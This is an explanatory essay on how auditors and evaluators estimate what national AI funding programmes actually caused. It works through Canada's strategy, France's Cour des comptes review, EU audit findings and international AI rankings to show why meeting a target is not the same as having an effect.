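# Judging counterfactual success in ex post audits of national AI programmes

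## What a counterfactual is and who audits national AI programmes

An ex post audit of a national AI programme examines what a government's support for artificial intelligence achieved, after the government has spent some or all of the money. Many governments now fund research posts, institutes, computing power and grants to firms under national AI strategies, and eventually a parliament or finance ministry asks whether the spending made a difference. To answer, an auditor has to compare the actual outcome with the counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been without the programme. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, auditors estimate it or substitute something else, and most problems in these audits arise at that step.

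### The effect of a programme

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, June 2026) aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. If Canada meets this target, the share will have risen by 48 percentage points, but the strategy may not have caused all of that rise. Canadian firms were taking up AI before the strategy existed, and half might have been using it by 2034 without the government's help. In that case, the strategy would account for 10 points of the rise, and the other 38 would have happened anyway.

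The effect of a programme is the outcome with the programme minus the outcome without it, which here is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The 48 is the outcome at the end minus the outcome at the start, which equals the effect only if nothing would have changed without the programme. A programme can also miss its target and still have a large effect. If adoption had reached 45% but would have stalled at 20% without the strategy, the government would have missed its target by a wide margin, but the effect would have been 25 points, more than double the 10 points in the first case.

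In 2034 Statistics Canada can measure the 60% by surveying firms, but it cannot observe the 50%, which is what would have happened if the government had never adopted the strategy. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better data cannot remove the problem, but they help a great deal with the estimate, because in practice evaluators use the record of other firms, other countries or earlier years and argue that it resembles what would have happened without the strategy.

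The counterfactual has to concern the same outcome, but Canada's baseline and target measure different ones. The 12% baseline is Statistics Canada's figure for businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, while the 60% target is the share that "will have adopted AI tools". The government notes that nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have experimented with generative AI tools, but only about one business in eight has formally built AI into its operations. If experimenting counts as adoption, Canada may have started much closer to 60% than the baseline suggests, and part of the 48-point difference would come from a change of definition.

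Auditors also have to define what "without the programme" means. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual British officials use to assess spending proposals before approval, calls the no-programme case "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing. Firms and public bodies go on pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. In Canada, business as usual includes a lot of AI policy, because the national AI strategy includes measures the government had already announced, such as more than C$2 billion of investment in computing capacity and a tax deduction from the 2025 budget. If an auditor removes only the new measures, the counterfactual Canada will have fairly high AI adoption, and the estimated effect will be small. Removing the earlier measures as well will produce a larger estimate. Either choice is defensible, provided the auditor states it.

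The Canadian government gives some indication of how productivity would grow without its AI strategy. It forecasts that AI will add between 0.3% and 1.1% a year to labour productivity "even before the Strategy's impacts". It also lists a 3% increase in GDP from labour productivity among the strategy's intended results. If hours worked stay the same, growth of 0.3% a year would produce that increase in about ten years, and growth of 1.1% a year would produce it in under three. An auditor who found a 3% increase in the national accounts could therefore not credit the strategy with any of it on that evidence alone.

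### What the programmes contain

A national AI programme usually combines several measures, and Canada's is typical. It funds research chairs, which are posts for leading scientists, and will raise their number from 130 to nearly 200. It supports three research institutes (Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute). It will build a public supercomputer and run a fund that gives smaller firms access to public computing power. To support adoption, it provides C$500 million through regional development agencies and C$500 million through a financing scheme at the state-owned Business Development Bank. Another C$50 million goes to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests AI models.

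The direct products of all this, such as the chairs, the machine and the loans, are outputs. The changes the government hopes will follow, such as better research or more firms using AI, are outcomes. The counterfactual for outputs is often easy to judge, since nobody else was going to build a public supercomputer. Outcomes are harder because the scientists who use the machine might have rented time from a cloud company, and the holder of a new chair might have stayed in Canada on an ordinary university salary. Among firms that do not use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they do not see how it benefits what they sell. The government treats this as a gap that advice and funding can close. But many of these firms might see the benefit for themselves once their competitors have tried AI, and the auditor needs to know how many.

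### From gross results to net ones

Economists who study regional aid and business support have terms for the ways a headline figure misleads. Deadweight is the part of a result that would have occurred anyway, like the 38 points above, and additionality is the rest. Displacement is a gain for recipients at the expense of others in the same country, as when a subsidised AI start-up hires engineers away from an unsubsidised one. Leakage abroad is benefit that ends up in other countries. The Canadian government complains that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere."

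Spillovers are effects on people or firms that did not receive support. They may well be good, as when a firm copies a technique from a funded neighbour. An audit that covers only recipients will miss them and can understate the programme's effect.

Selection bias distorts the measured effect of a programme when those who get support already differed from those who do not. If 70% of funded firms use AI three years after a grant scheme, against 40% of unfunded firms, the gap is 30 points. But firms that apply for AI grants tend to want AI already, and perhaps 60% of the funded firms would have adopted it without a grant. In that case, the grants raised adoption among them by 10 points, and the other 20 points are selection bias.

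To turn a gross result into a net one, analysts usually multiply a series of corrections together:

net result = gross result × (1 − deadweight) × (1 − displacement) × (1 − leakage) × multiplier

Suppose the managers of an AI fund count 1,000 jobs in the firms they supported. If 40% of those jobs would have existed anyway, 600 remain. If a quarter of the 600 came at the expense of other domestic firms, 450 remain. If a tenth of the 450 are abroad, 405 remain. A multiplier of 1.2, which allows for the further jobs that arise when the supported firms and their staff spend money, brings the total to 486.

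1,000 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 486

Each percentage applies to what the previous step left over. Adding 40, 25 and 10 and taking 75% off the gross figure gives 300, which is wrong.

British officials got this method from the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a manual for local growth and housing schemes. The guide also covers substitution, where a firm replaces one kind of worker with another to qualify for support without employing more people or producing more. The government has since withdrawn the guide as no longer current, but the Treasury still uses the same terms.

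Every factor in the sum is itself a counterfactual estimate. A deadweight of 40% means that 400 of the jobs would exist without the fund. Displacement is an estimate of the jobs that rival firms would have kept, and the multiplier depends on an estimate of what shops and suppliers would otherwise have earned. Leakage is the closest to a simple count, since payrolls show where people work, but the analyst still has to know which of the jobs abroad are additional. Small errors compound, so the true answer is 312 if each of the three deductions is ten points too low, and 714 if each is ten points too high.

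The percentages often come from older programmes. The UK government's *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* gathered figures on deadweight, displacement and other adjustments from over 280 evaluations to provide benchmarks for other analysts. These benchmarks are better than guesses, but the evaluations covered economic development and regeneration. An analyst who applies their deadweight figure to a compute subsidy assumes that AI researchers would be as likely to go ahead with their projects without free computing power as property developers would be without a grant.

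The sum has a more basic problem when used for a whole country. HM Treasury tells officials to assume full displacement of jobs at national level, meaning that every worker a project hires leaves a job elsewhere in the economy. The answer is then zero, whatever the other factors are. Officials who want to assume otherwise need compelling evidence and their chief economist's signature. The Treasury also tells them to leave out multipliers of this kind when they compare options, because almost any public spending produces them. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall (2026) think the Treasury should describe these multipliers in more detail, including the risks of misapplying them.

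These are rules for appraisal, the assessment of a proposal before approval, and an auditor looking back may find evidence that displacement was less than total. They are still a good starting point for judging a promise like Canada's to "help create up to 250,000 new jobs" through AI adoption by 2031. That is a gross number. Under the British default, the net number is assumed to be zero unless evidence shows otherwise, and the programme's benefits have to come from making work more productive, for example through better skills or the spread of new ideas.

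### Who does the judging

Audit offices, such as the UK National Audit Office and the French Cour des comptes, are independent public bodies that examine government spending for parliament. Their common standards come from INTOSAI, the international organisation of such offices. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2025) apply to every kind of public audit. There are separate standards for financial audits, which check whether the accounts are right, compliance audits, which check whether officials followed the rules, and performance audits, the only kind in which the counterfactual arises.

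Under INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Principles* (2019), a performance auditor examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness. For a public supercomputer, economy means that the state bought suitable machines in good time and at the best price. Efficiency compares outputs with inputs, for instance hours of computing per dollar. Effectiveness means that the programme met its objectives and achieved the intended results. An auditor can judge much of economy and efficiency from invoices and usage logs. Effectiveness is harder to judge because "achieved the intended results" can mean either that the results occurred or that the programme caused them. Under the first reading, an auditor need only compare outcomes with the government's own targets, which is roughly how French and EU auditors have approached AI spending. Canada's 60% would pass that test even if the programme had no effect.

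International reviewers, above all the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, can compare one country with thirty others. No national auditor does this routinely, but international reviewers have no power to demand a ministry's files. Douglas Nevison's *A Model Evaluation Framework for Industrial Policy in Canada* (2025), a paper for the think tank IRPP, collects their findings on industrial policy, the targeted business support that includes much AI spending. OECD economists have found that evaluation in this field is weak compared with health or education, and that there is little consensus on whether the measures work. They also note that studies of single firms cannot easily assess a whole package of policies, while studies of whole industries or countries are badly placed to show that a policy caused anything. A national AI strategy is a package,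 so its auditors face both problems.

Evaluators try to measure what a programme caused. They work in ministries, universities and consultancies, and they have more time and more specialised methods than most auditors. Canadian law requires departments to evaluate, once every five years, each ongoing programme of grants and contributions that averages C$5 million a year or more. Nevison points out that tax breaks are exempt, which matters for AI because the 2026 strategy relies partly on a research tax credit and a new investment deduction to attract private money. Departments also have considerable freedom over which results they publish. Citing earlier work by John Mayne, Nevison notes that an evaluator inside a ministry can hardly be expected to question the existence of a programme that the minister has endorsed.

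Auditors depend on evaluators more than the formal division of labour suggests, because an audit office typically starts work years after a programme's launch. If no one recorded the starting position or kept track of unfunded firms, the office cannot go back and do so.

### What official guidance asks of an impact evaluation

The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, separates three kinds of study. A process evaluation examines how officials delivered a programme, a value-for-money evaluation examines whether the benefits justified the costs, and an impact evaluation examines what difference the programme made. An impact evaluation has to address, among other questions, "What would have happened anyway?" The guidance also distinguishes evaluation from benefits management, which routinely tracks whether the hoped-for changes are happening but not what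 caused them. By this definition, watching Canadian adoption climb from 12% towards 60% is benefits management. It is useful, but it cannot show whether the programme caused 10 points of that rise or all 48.

When evaluators estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group of people, firms or places without the programme, the UK government requires the group to be comparable, the data to be good and plentiful enough, and the effect to be large enough to distinguish from random variation. Meeting these conditions usually means planning before launch. Officials may need to collect baseline data or start the programme later in some areas. They can also award support by a cut-off score, so that applicants who narrowly missed it can serve as the comparison group.

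According to the same guidance, this becomes difficult when a programme starts everywhere at once, has many parts, changes while it runs or affects its goal through a long chain of other influences. A national AI strategy has most of these features. Canada's government even makes "a commitment to dynamism" part of its plan. But the chairs, the regional adoption money and the compute fund all have limited places or budgets, so some applicants will probably miss out, and evaluators can compare them with the winners. Evaluators could therefore learn the effect of each large component reasonably well without ever learning the effect of the whole strategy.

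For cases without a usable comparison group, the UK government recommends theory-based evaluation, in which evaluators set out the chain of causes by which the programme should work, test each link and try to rule out rival explanations. It acknowledges that this does not typically produce a single number. It also allows evaluators to skip the counterfactual in very simple cases. For example, if a project brings piped water to a village and people then spend less time fetching water, evaluators don't need a comparison village. But they must be confident that nothing else would have changed, and they cannot be confident of that with AI adoption.

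The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a move from "measuring what happened" towards learning how to improve programmes while they run. This is sensible management, but it means that the programme at the end differs from the one at the start, which makes it harder to say what "with the programme" refers to. The UK government seems aware of this, and adds that such rapid testing does not replace a proper evaluation of the whole programme.

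At the appraisal stage, HM Treasury asks officials to plan the later evaluation and to describe business as usual fairly. Officials may be tempted to paint too bleak a picture of what would happen without the programme, because that makes the programme look more attractive. Their forecast is often the only counterfactual on file when the audit begins, and auditors should read it knowing that the officials who wrote it were seeking funding.

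Canada has general rules on evaluation, but Nevison, a former official, thinks it lacks an adequate framework for industrial policy. His proposal, which is not binding, is meant to fill that gap. He recommends an evaluation plan, baseline data and measurable indicators before a programme begins, a central evaluation unit close to the prime minister, and publication of every evaluation. He also wants departments to keep data on firms whose applications were rejected. OECD economists report that governments seldom collect this data, though Canada's Strategic Innovation Fund, a large federal subsidy scheme, already does something similar. This is probably the best value of his recommendations, since the applications are already on file and the main extra cost is following up the rejected firms.

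He also supports a faster study to inform budget decisions, which a central team could finish within four months. It would assess how likely it is that a programme contributes to its goals, without trying to confirm the causal links. That may be the best evidence available in time for a minister deciding in the spring whether to renew a fund. It would not establish whether Canadian adoption would have been 50% or 20% without the strategy.

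## Comparing results with the programme's own targets

Audit offices usually judge a national AI programme by comparing its results with the government's targets. Using a target in place of a counterfactual saves a lot of work because officials have already set the target. But meeting it is evidence that the programme had an effect only if the country would not have met it anyway, so the auditor still needs a counterfactual.

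### How French auditors proceeded

The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) applies the usual method to the first two phases of France's AI strategy. The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly paid for research, and the second, from 2023 to 2025, was meant to spread AI through the economy. The auditors opened their inquiry in February 2025, collected documents from about twenty public bodies, interviewed about fifty people and published their report in November.

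The auditors began by listing the state's promises. In March 2018 the French president announced a strategy covering research and higher education, open data, help for the industries that AI would change most, and ethics. The announcement followed a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, and the auditors sorted his recommendations by the phase in which the state had acted on them. About a third still largely awaited action in 2025. This count covers only what the government did, so a recommendation that the state carried out is recorded as done even if nothing changed as a result.

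The next step, reconstructing the spending, proved much harder. The money for the first phase came from existing ministry budgets and several investment funds, and nobody had kept a full record of it. Officials had great difficulty assembling consistent figures for the auditors, largely because they could not easily tell how much of a general research or innovation budget belonged to the AI strategy. With that caution, the Cour des comptes arrived at these amounts for 2018–2022:

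| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 |
| Business and the economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state committed 83% of what it had planned overall, but the share varied widely by area. Research received about a third more than planned, business support received less than a third of its planned budget, and the higher education part never happened. An evaluator looking for the strategy's effects on French companies would be looking for the effects of €114 million spread over five years.

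The auditors could not do the same for private money. The government had announced several different figures for what companies contributed to the first phase, none based on a rigorous method, and the auditors could not establish a reliable one. This matters for additionality because governments often justify such programmes by pointing to the private investment they attract. Without knowing how much companies spent, nobody can estimate how much of it they would have spent anyway.

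The auditors then checked how much of the planned money had been spent. In November 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money for the second phase, but it budgeted only €1,055 million, about 30% less. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The Cour des comptes puts the rate of spending at 35%, which is the share of committed money that had been paid. Payments were 27% of the whole budget.

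The largest item was the €360 million that the state set aside for the "IA Clusters", university centres for AI research and teaching. The state announced them in November 2021 but did not make the first commitments until the end of 2024, two years after the universities had submitted their bids. By mid-2025 it had paid €61 million.

As in Canada, the boundary of the programme affects what an auditor can conclude. The body that runs France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that pays for the second phase, estimated that the plan had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024. By mid-2025, the state had committed about a quarter of that under the AI strategy. A counterfactual that removes the strategy but keeps France 2030 still includes most of the public AI money.

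### What the French targets could show

The last step is to compare results with targets, but the auditors had little to compare with. The government had attached some "indicators of success" to the second phase in 2021. Then budgets shrank, generative AI arrived, and the government changed its priorities. In 2024 officials settled on four indicators with targets for 2025 and 2030. One was the number of people who earned a degree or certificate in AI through funded courses, with targets of 50,000 by 2025 and 400,000 by 2030. Another was the share of firms with more than ten staff that use AI, with targets of 15% and 40% for off-the-shelf tools and 7% and 20% for tools adapted to the firm. For the other two, France was to lead the EU in rankings of AI research and in the money raised by AI start-ups.

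The training target measures output, so the government can meet it by funding courses that students would have taken anyway. It can likewise report nine clusters, although seven of them existed in some form before it selected them. Four had already received support as AI institutes in the first phase, and three had developed over several years outside that scheme, with strategy money for individual research chairs.

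Meeting the 2025 adoption targets is weak evidence that the programme worked, even though they concern an outcome. Officials chose them in 2024, when employees were already bringing generative AI into their firms without help from the state. A target set only a year ahead in those conditions is close to a forecast of adoption without the programme, so meeting it shows mainly that the forecast was good. The 2030 targets give policy more time to have an effect, but they also give firms more time to adopt AI by themselves.

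The state gave €10 million, or 1% of the second phase's budget, to helping firms adopt AI through a single scheme, IA Booster. If the share of firms using off-the-shelf AI does reach 40%, a scheme of this size can hardly explain the rise.

The same caution applies to failure. The Cour des comptes concludes that AI did not spread through the economy faster, as had been expected. It notes that support for firms was modest and recommends that the state provide much more over the next five years. This assumes that more support would have led to faster adoption. That counterfactual claim may well be true, but the auditors did not test it. The state's IA Booster scheme might have provided some evidence if anyone had compared the firms it advised with similar firms it did not advise.

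The auditors credit the first phase with having "contributed" to getting French AI research and innovation under way, a word that could describe almost any share of the progress. They cite France's rise in international rankings and the appearance of French generative AI firms. They also report that the number of French AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000, and that these firms raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. Investors in many countries were backing AI start-ups in those years, so some of the doubling would have occurred without the strategy.

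### What auditors may judge

This restraint is partly legal. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 does not entitle the head of the National Audit Office to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. Audit offices under such rules have to accept the government's aims, so targets, which state those aims in numbers, are a natural standard for judging results.

An auditor can in principle accept a programme's aim and still ask what would have happened without the programme. A government may want 40% of firms to use AI, and the auditor may find that its scheme made no difference to how many do. But that finding comes very close to a political judgement that the scheme should not exist, so an audit office that has to keep out of politics has a reason to avoid making such a finding.

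This cannot be the whole explanation, because the French auditors have more freedom. The constitution gives them the task of helping parliament and the government evaluate public policies, and they criticised the aims of the AI strategy. They named five areas that the state had neglected, including training and data, and told it to put them at the centre of its policy. The Cour des comptes had also evaluated the research part of the first phase in April 2023. The twelve offices that took part in the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) of EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit offices, also work under different mandates, but the project as a whole concentrated on how well prepared governments were.

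Procedure probably matters as much as law. Before publishing, the French auditors must send their findings to the ministries and other bodies concerned and consider the replies, which they must also print as an annex to the report. A ministry can hardly dispute that the state paid out €289 million, since the figure comes from the state's own records, but it can dispute any estimate of what firms would have done without help, and it will usually know the firms better than the auditors do. An office that has to defend each finding this way will tend to prefer findings about payments and dates.

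### The evaluation that France did not carry out

The auditors did note that the state had launched the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first, and had begun a third in February 2025 without a thorough evaluation of either. A commission on AI, chaired jointly by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, had advised the president in 2024, but its members did not present their report as an evaluation. Nobody had made a detailed comparison with other countries' AI policies either.

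The Cour des comptes calls a thorough evaluation indispensable and wants one soon. It wants the evaluation to cover the main measures since 2018, assess their impact against the aims the state was pursuing, and lead to performance indicators for adjusting the policy. The auditors suggest involving the government's inspectorates and the agencies that run France 2030. Those agencies hold the best data, but they also chose the projects and paid out the money, so they would be evaluating their own decisions.

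The auditors do not say how the evaluators should estimate the counterfactual. "Impact against the aims" could mean the effect of each measure or another check on whether the targets were met. The auditors' review of their own earlier advice shows how easily the second reading can be adopted. In 2023 they recommended that the ministries agree on objectives and priority indicators for AI policy. In 2025 they marked this as done because the four indicators now existed. Yet they also explain in the 2025 report that the government uses these indicators for publicity, and that updating them only once a year limits their value for running the strategy.

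In July 2026 the French MP Antoine Valentin asked the minister for AI, in the written question *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, for a target-by-target account of both phases of the strategy. One target was for France to capture 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as vehicles and robots, by 2025. According to Valentin, the post of national coordinator for AI was vacant between July 2025 and March 2026, which probably made an evaluation harder to organise. But even a complete answer would only compare results with targets.

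France 2030's supervisory committee, the Comité de surveillance des investissements d'avenir, lists measuring impact among its six priorities. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, observed in 2026 that the committee had published no report in 2024 or 2025.

In October 2026 the same French audit office estimated deadweight in its mid-term review of France 2030, which it had not done in its review of the AI strategy a year earlier. It concluded that nearly half of the 7,377 projects the plan had funded would have gone ahead without public money, according to Journal du Net's *La Cour des comptes pointe l'efficacité limitée du plan France 2030* (2026). The estimate shows that an audit office can assess the counterfactual if it chooses to.

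The figure cannot be applied directly to AI, since the plan also pays for nuclear power, hydrogen and cleaner industry. It also doesn't show that half the money had no effect, because the auditors counted projects, and large projects may differ from small ones. A project that would have gone ahead anyway may also have been bigger or quicker with the grant. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that the AI strategy's commitments and payments show what it achieved. By the end of 2025 the state had signed contracts worth €33.4 billion under France 2030, and the auditors praised how quickly the plan had grown. But a plan can grow quickly by funding projects that were ready to start, which are the most likely to go ahead without help.

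### The European Union's investment targets

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, found a different problem in its Special Report 08/2024. The EU had targets, but the auditors considered them too vague and out of date to be of much use. In 2018 the EU set a goal of €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was to contribute €1.5 billion from the EU budget in the first period and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

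The EU's own €1 billion is 5% of the yearly target. The rest has to come from governments and companies, and the auditors found that it was never clear how much each member state would contribute. Meeting or missing a target of this kind is very weak evidence about the programme's effect because, as with Canada's adoption target, the EU could meet it without having influenced anyone, or miss it and still have raised investment.

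The auditors examined the Commission's coordination of the EU's 2018 and 2021 AI plans, EU schemes to help companies use and expand AI innovations, and AI research funded between 2014 and 2022. They found that the Commission had generally increased spending on AI research but had not significantly raised private co-financing. EU-funded testing facilities and shared data spaces were slow to start, and capital support for innovative firms was modest. The Commission had also not set up a proper system for monitoring the investments' performance.

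The finding on co-financing comes closest to a statement about impact. But flat private funding does not prove that public money failed to attract any, because private funding might otherwise have fallen. The auditors also report that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. This compares the EU with another economy instead of its own targets, which raises other difficulties.

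National governments replied in November 2024, in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). The ministers agreed that the 2018 targets could no longer serve as a benchmark and asked the Commission to work out new ones with the member states. But they warned that binding national targets might distort investment by making countries duplicate one another's research. They also pointed out that the audit covered research support only up to 2022 and regulation up to 2023, so it left out later measures such as the EU's AI Office. They invited the auditors to follow up.

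This reply shows a weakness of using targets as the standard, which is that the government that set them can withdraw them. By 2024 the ministers and the auditors agreed that the old targets meant little, but there were no new ones yet, so there was no agreed standard for judging the years since 2018. France had replaced its indicators halfway through the second phase, for understandable reasons. Such changes would not affect a counterfactual estimate, because what European firms would have invested without EU policy does not depend on the Commission's targets.

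The ministers were less willing to support the collection of better evidence. The auditors had recommended that the Commission tag its financial support for AI so that it could track the money. The Council of the European Union answered that the effort should go into bringing research results to market, and that recipients should not face a heavier monitoring burden. It accepted the need for measurable indicators, provided that they placed no extra burden on recipients or governments. The concern is reasonable, since small firms already complain about the paperwork that comes with EU grants. But evaluators cannot compare AI-funded projects with anything unless they can identify them. Tagging would mostly fall on the officials who manage the grants, and it is much less work than reconstructing the spending years later, as the French auditors had to do.

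The ministers also suggested sending recipients a questionnaire after their grants end, to find out what became of the results. This would improve the record of outcomes but would not by itself show what the funding changed. They welcomed the Commission's work on a new framework for monitoring national AI strategies, public and private investment, and the uptake of AI.

### Twelve audit offices with one questionnaire

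We might learn more about a counterfactual from several countries' records than from one country's targets. The parallel audit that twelve offices published in March 2026 was an opportunity to test this. The Israeli office led the project, and the others came from Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The offices voted on the topics, settled on nine, and turned them into more than 92 questions. The answers were yes or no, numbers, or descriptions, and the Israeli team grouped the descriptions under common terms so that it could compare them.

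Comparison across countries worked best for the simplest questions. Roughly half of the countries reported published guidelines on AI, and all of them reported a body responsible for oversight and a shortage of AI experts. Budgets were harder to compare because fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, and the rest included AI in wider digital budgets. Differences in measurement also limited comparisons of computing infrastructure, and some offices could not get answers to every question. It was also unclear what counted as "national", since Switzerland's AI strategy may cover only the federal administration.

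The questionnaire dealt mostly with preparedness, meaning whether a government has a strategy, a budget, rules, data and staff. Two countries with identical answers could have obtained very different results. EUROSAI draws one conclusion about causes, that strategies lead to action more effectively where responsibility and coordination between ministries are clear. That is plausible, but governments that coordinate well probably do many other things well too, and twelve countries are too few to separate the effect of coordination from the effects of those other things.

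Many countries reported productivity gains from AI projects inside government, but they had not consistently built monitoring and evaluation into the projects, and their indicators mostly measured efficiency. EUROSAI concludes that governments are introducing AI faster than they are learning to prove or compare its impact, and it recommends a common minimum of reporting for such projects. If the offices repeat the exercise, a few shared definitions, especially of what counts as AI spending, would probably help later evaluators more than another set of 92 questions.

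### The case for auditing delivery

One advantage of delivery audits is that they are quick by the standards of evaluation. The French auditors took about nine months from opening their inquiry to publishing the report, including about three months of fieldwork. A study that follows funded and unfunded firms until their results appear would take years, and parliament may have to decide on the next phase before then. The French government announced its third phase in the same month the inquiry opened.

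Comparisons with a programme's own targets can also be checked. A reader who doubts that the state had paid the clusters €61 million by June 2025 can in principle look in the accounts, and a second auditor should reach the same figure. Two competent economists, however, may well produce different estimates of how much research those universities would have done without the money, and neither could prove the other wrong from the records.

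Finally, a study of impact needs the facts about delivery. By mid-2025 the state had paid out 27% of the second phase's budget, so most of the money could not yet have had an effect. An evaluator who did not know this might have found little change and concluded that the strategy had failed. Estimates of value for money also depend on how much was delivered. Suppose that the business part of the first phase led to €200 million of extra output. That is about €0.51 for each euro of the €390 million the state planned, but €1.75 for each euro of the €114 million it committed. The evaluator needs the auditors' work on the accounts to know which amount to divide by.

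These are good reasons for auditing delivery first, but they don't justify treating a met target as an effect of the programme. The risk of that mistake is greatest when no other study follows the audit. Auditors could reduce it with little extra work by using their access to the files to check whether ministries are keeping the records that a later evaluation will need. For the French clusters, those records would be the losing bids, the nine winning bids and the jury's assessments of both.

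## Comparing the country with other countries

Auditors who do not want to rely on a government's own targets can compare the country with others. If French AI research has grown faster than research elsewhere, France's national AI strategy may be the reason, and the other countries' growth gives some idea of what France would have achieved without it. The loosest way to compare countries is to quote a ranking. International reviewers such as the OECD compare countries' policies in more detail. A third method, synthetic control, combines several countries into a statistical stand-in for the one under audit, and is the only one of the three that produces an estimate of the counterfactual.

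### How an AI ranking is made

French and Canadian auditors and evaluators have used the Global AI Index, created by the British news company Tortoise Media and now published under the name of *The Observer*. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes how nine such indexes work. The 2024 edition of the Global AI Index covered 83 countries and used 122 indicators, from patents and start-up investment to public trust in AI. Its compilers sort the indicators into seven groups, score each country on each group and add up the weighted scores. Some indicators measure a country's total AI capacity, while others measure capacity relative to its population or economy, which helps small countries.

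A country's overall rank depends heavily on the weights. Upadhyay's *Global AI Index in a Glance* reports that in the 2023 edition research counted for 26% of the score, commercial activity 24%, talent 15%, development 14%, infrastructure 11%, the operating environment 6% and government strategy 4%. Saudi Arabia came first that year for government strategy but 31st overall.

A country can lose its place in a ranking without anything changing at home. Suppose an index gives equal weight to private investment in AI and to research. The country with the most investment scores 100 on that indicator, and the others score in proportion. Country A attracts 40% as much investment as the leader and country B attracts 20%, but B scores higher on research. The leader then doubles its investment, while investment and research in A and B stay the same.

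| | Investment score | Research score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at first | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| B, at first | 20 | 65 | 42.5 |
| A, after the leader doubles its investment | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| B, after the leader doubles its investment | 10 | 65 | 37.5 |

B has overtaken A, although neither country has changed. The leader's growth halved A's advantage in investment but did not affect B's advantage in research. Changing the weights can also put B ahead. If the compilers keep the original scores but raise the weight of research from 50% to 60%, A gets 46 and B gets 47.

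Many indicators also have little to do with AI policy. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index includes the reliability of the postal service, and the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, includes mobile phone subscriptions. Other indicators measure the policy itself. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool gives countries credit for having a national AI strategy, passing AI laws and mentioning AI in parliament, so an auditor who uses such a score to judge a strategy is partly counting the strategy as its own result.

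### France's rise from 13th to fifth

The Cour des comptes cites as a sign of progress that France rose from 13th place in the Global AI Index published in September 2024 to fifth in September 2025. These dates appear to be one edition late. Guillaume Avrin, then the national coordinator for AI, wrote in the French magazine ActuIA in December 2024 that France had gone from 13th in 2023 to fifth in 2024. A French government dossier, translated into Japanese by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), gives the same years as Avrin.

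In the 2025 edition France was sixth, according to Taiwan News. South Korea was fifth, having been sixth the year before in a table by the think tank Chatham House, so the two countries seem to have changed places. The index itself changed each time:

| Edition | Countries | Indicators | France's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 62 | 111 | 13th |
| 2024 | 83 | 122 | 5th |
| 2025 | 93 | 108 | 6th |

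The correct dates make it harder to credit the second phase of the French strategy with France's rise in the ranking. The 2024 edition appeared in September 2024, before the state had committed any money to the university clusters. A €58 million call for shared generative AI resources had made its first commitments only in June. Research funding from the first phase had been in place longer, but it doesn't easily explain a rise of eight places between one edition and the next.

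Some of the jump may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators in 2024, as SecurityInformed (2024) reported at the launch. Puerta Pereira notes that changes in rank reflect updates to the method as well as new data. The larger number of countries could not have directly raised France's rank, but new indicators can move a country up or down.

Other countries also made large jumps in that edition. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024), the United Arab Emirates rose from 34th to 12th in research and from 39th to ninth in development. Research capacity rarely grows that fast. The 2024 edition gave credit for building and openly releasing large AI models, which both France and the Emirates had done by then. If this credit was new or larger than before, it would explain part of both rises. Some of the French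 gain would then be real but come mostly from a few companies, and the auditor would have to ask whether they would have started in France without the strategy.

### Choosing the ranking

The French auditors also cite Stanford's ranking, on which France rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023 for research, training and infrastructure. France was sixth on the full ranking published in November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which runs the ranking. The ranking covers 36 countries and uses 42 indicators in eight groups, with weights chosen by a panel of experts (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). Users can change those weights, and looking at only three groups amounts to giving the other five a weight of zero.

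The auditors' reason for the choice is sensible, since public bodies lead in these three areas and a public strategy should show its effects there first. But the index measures "training" with Stanford's education group, whose two indicators both concern AI degree courses taught in English. This does not match what the French strategy funds. France could meet its target of 400,000 people trained by 2030 entirely through courses in French without changing this part of its score.

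Stanford seems to revise its results for past years too. The UK was third in the November 2024 release, but Republic World (2025) reported that the UK had climbed from sixth to fifth in the next one. Both statements can be true only if Stanford recalculated the earlier year, probably because the indicators or weights had changed. An auditor who took the UK's rank from each release would record a fall from third to fifth, while one who used only the new release would record a rise.

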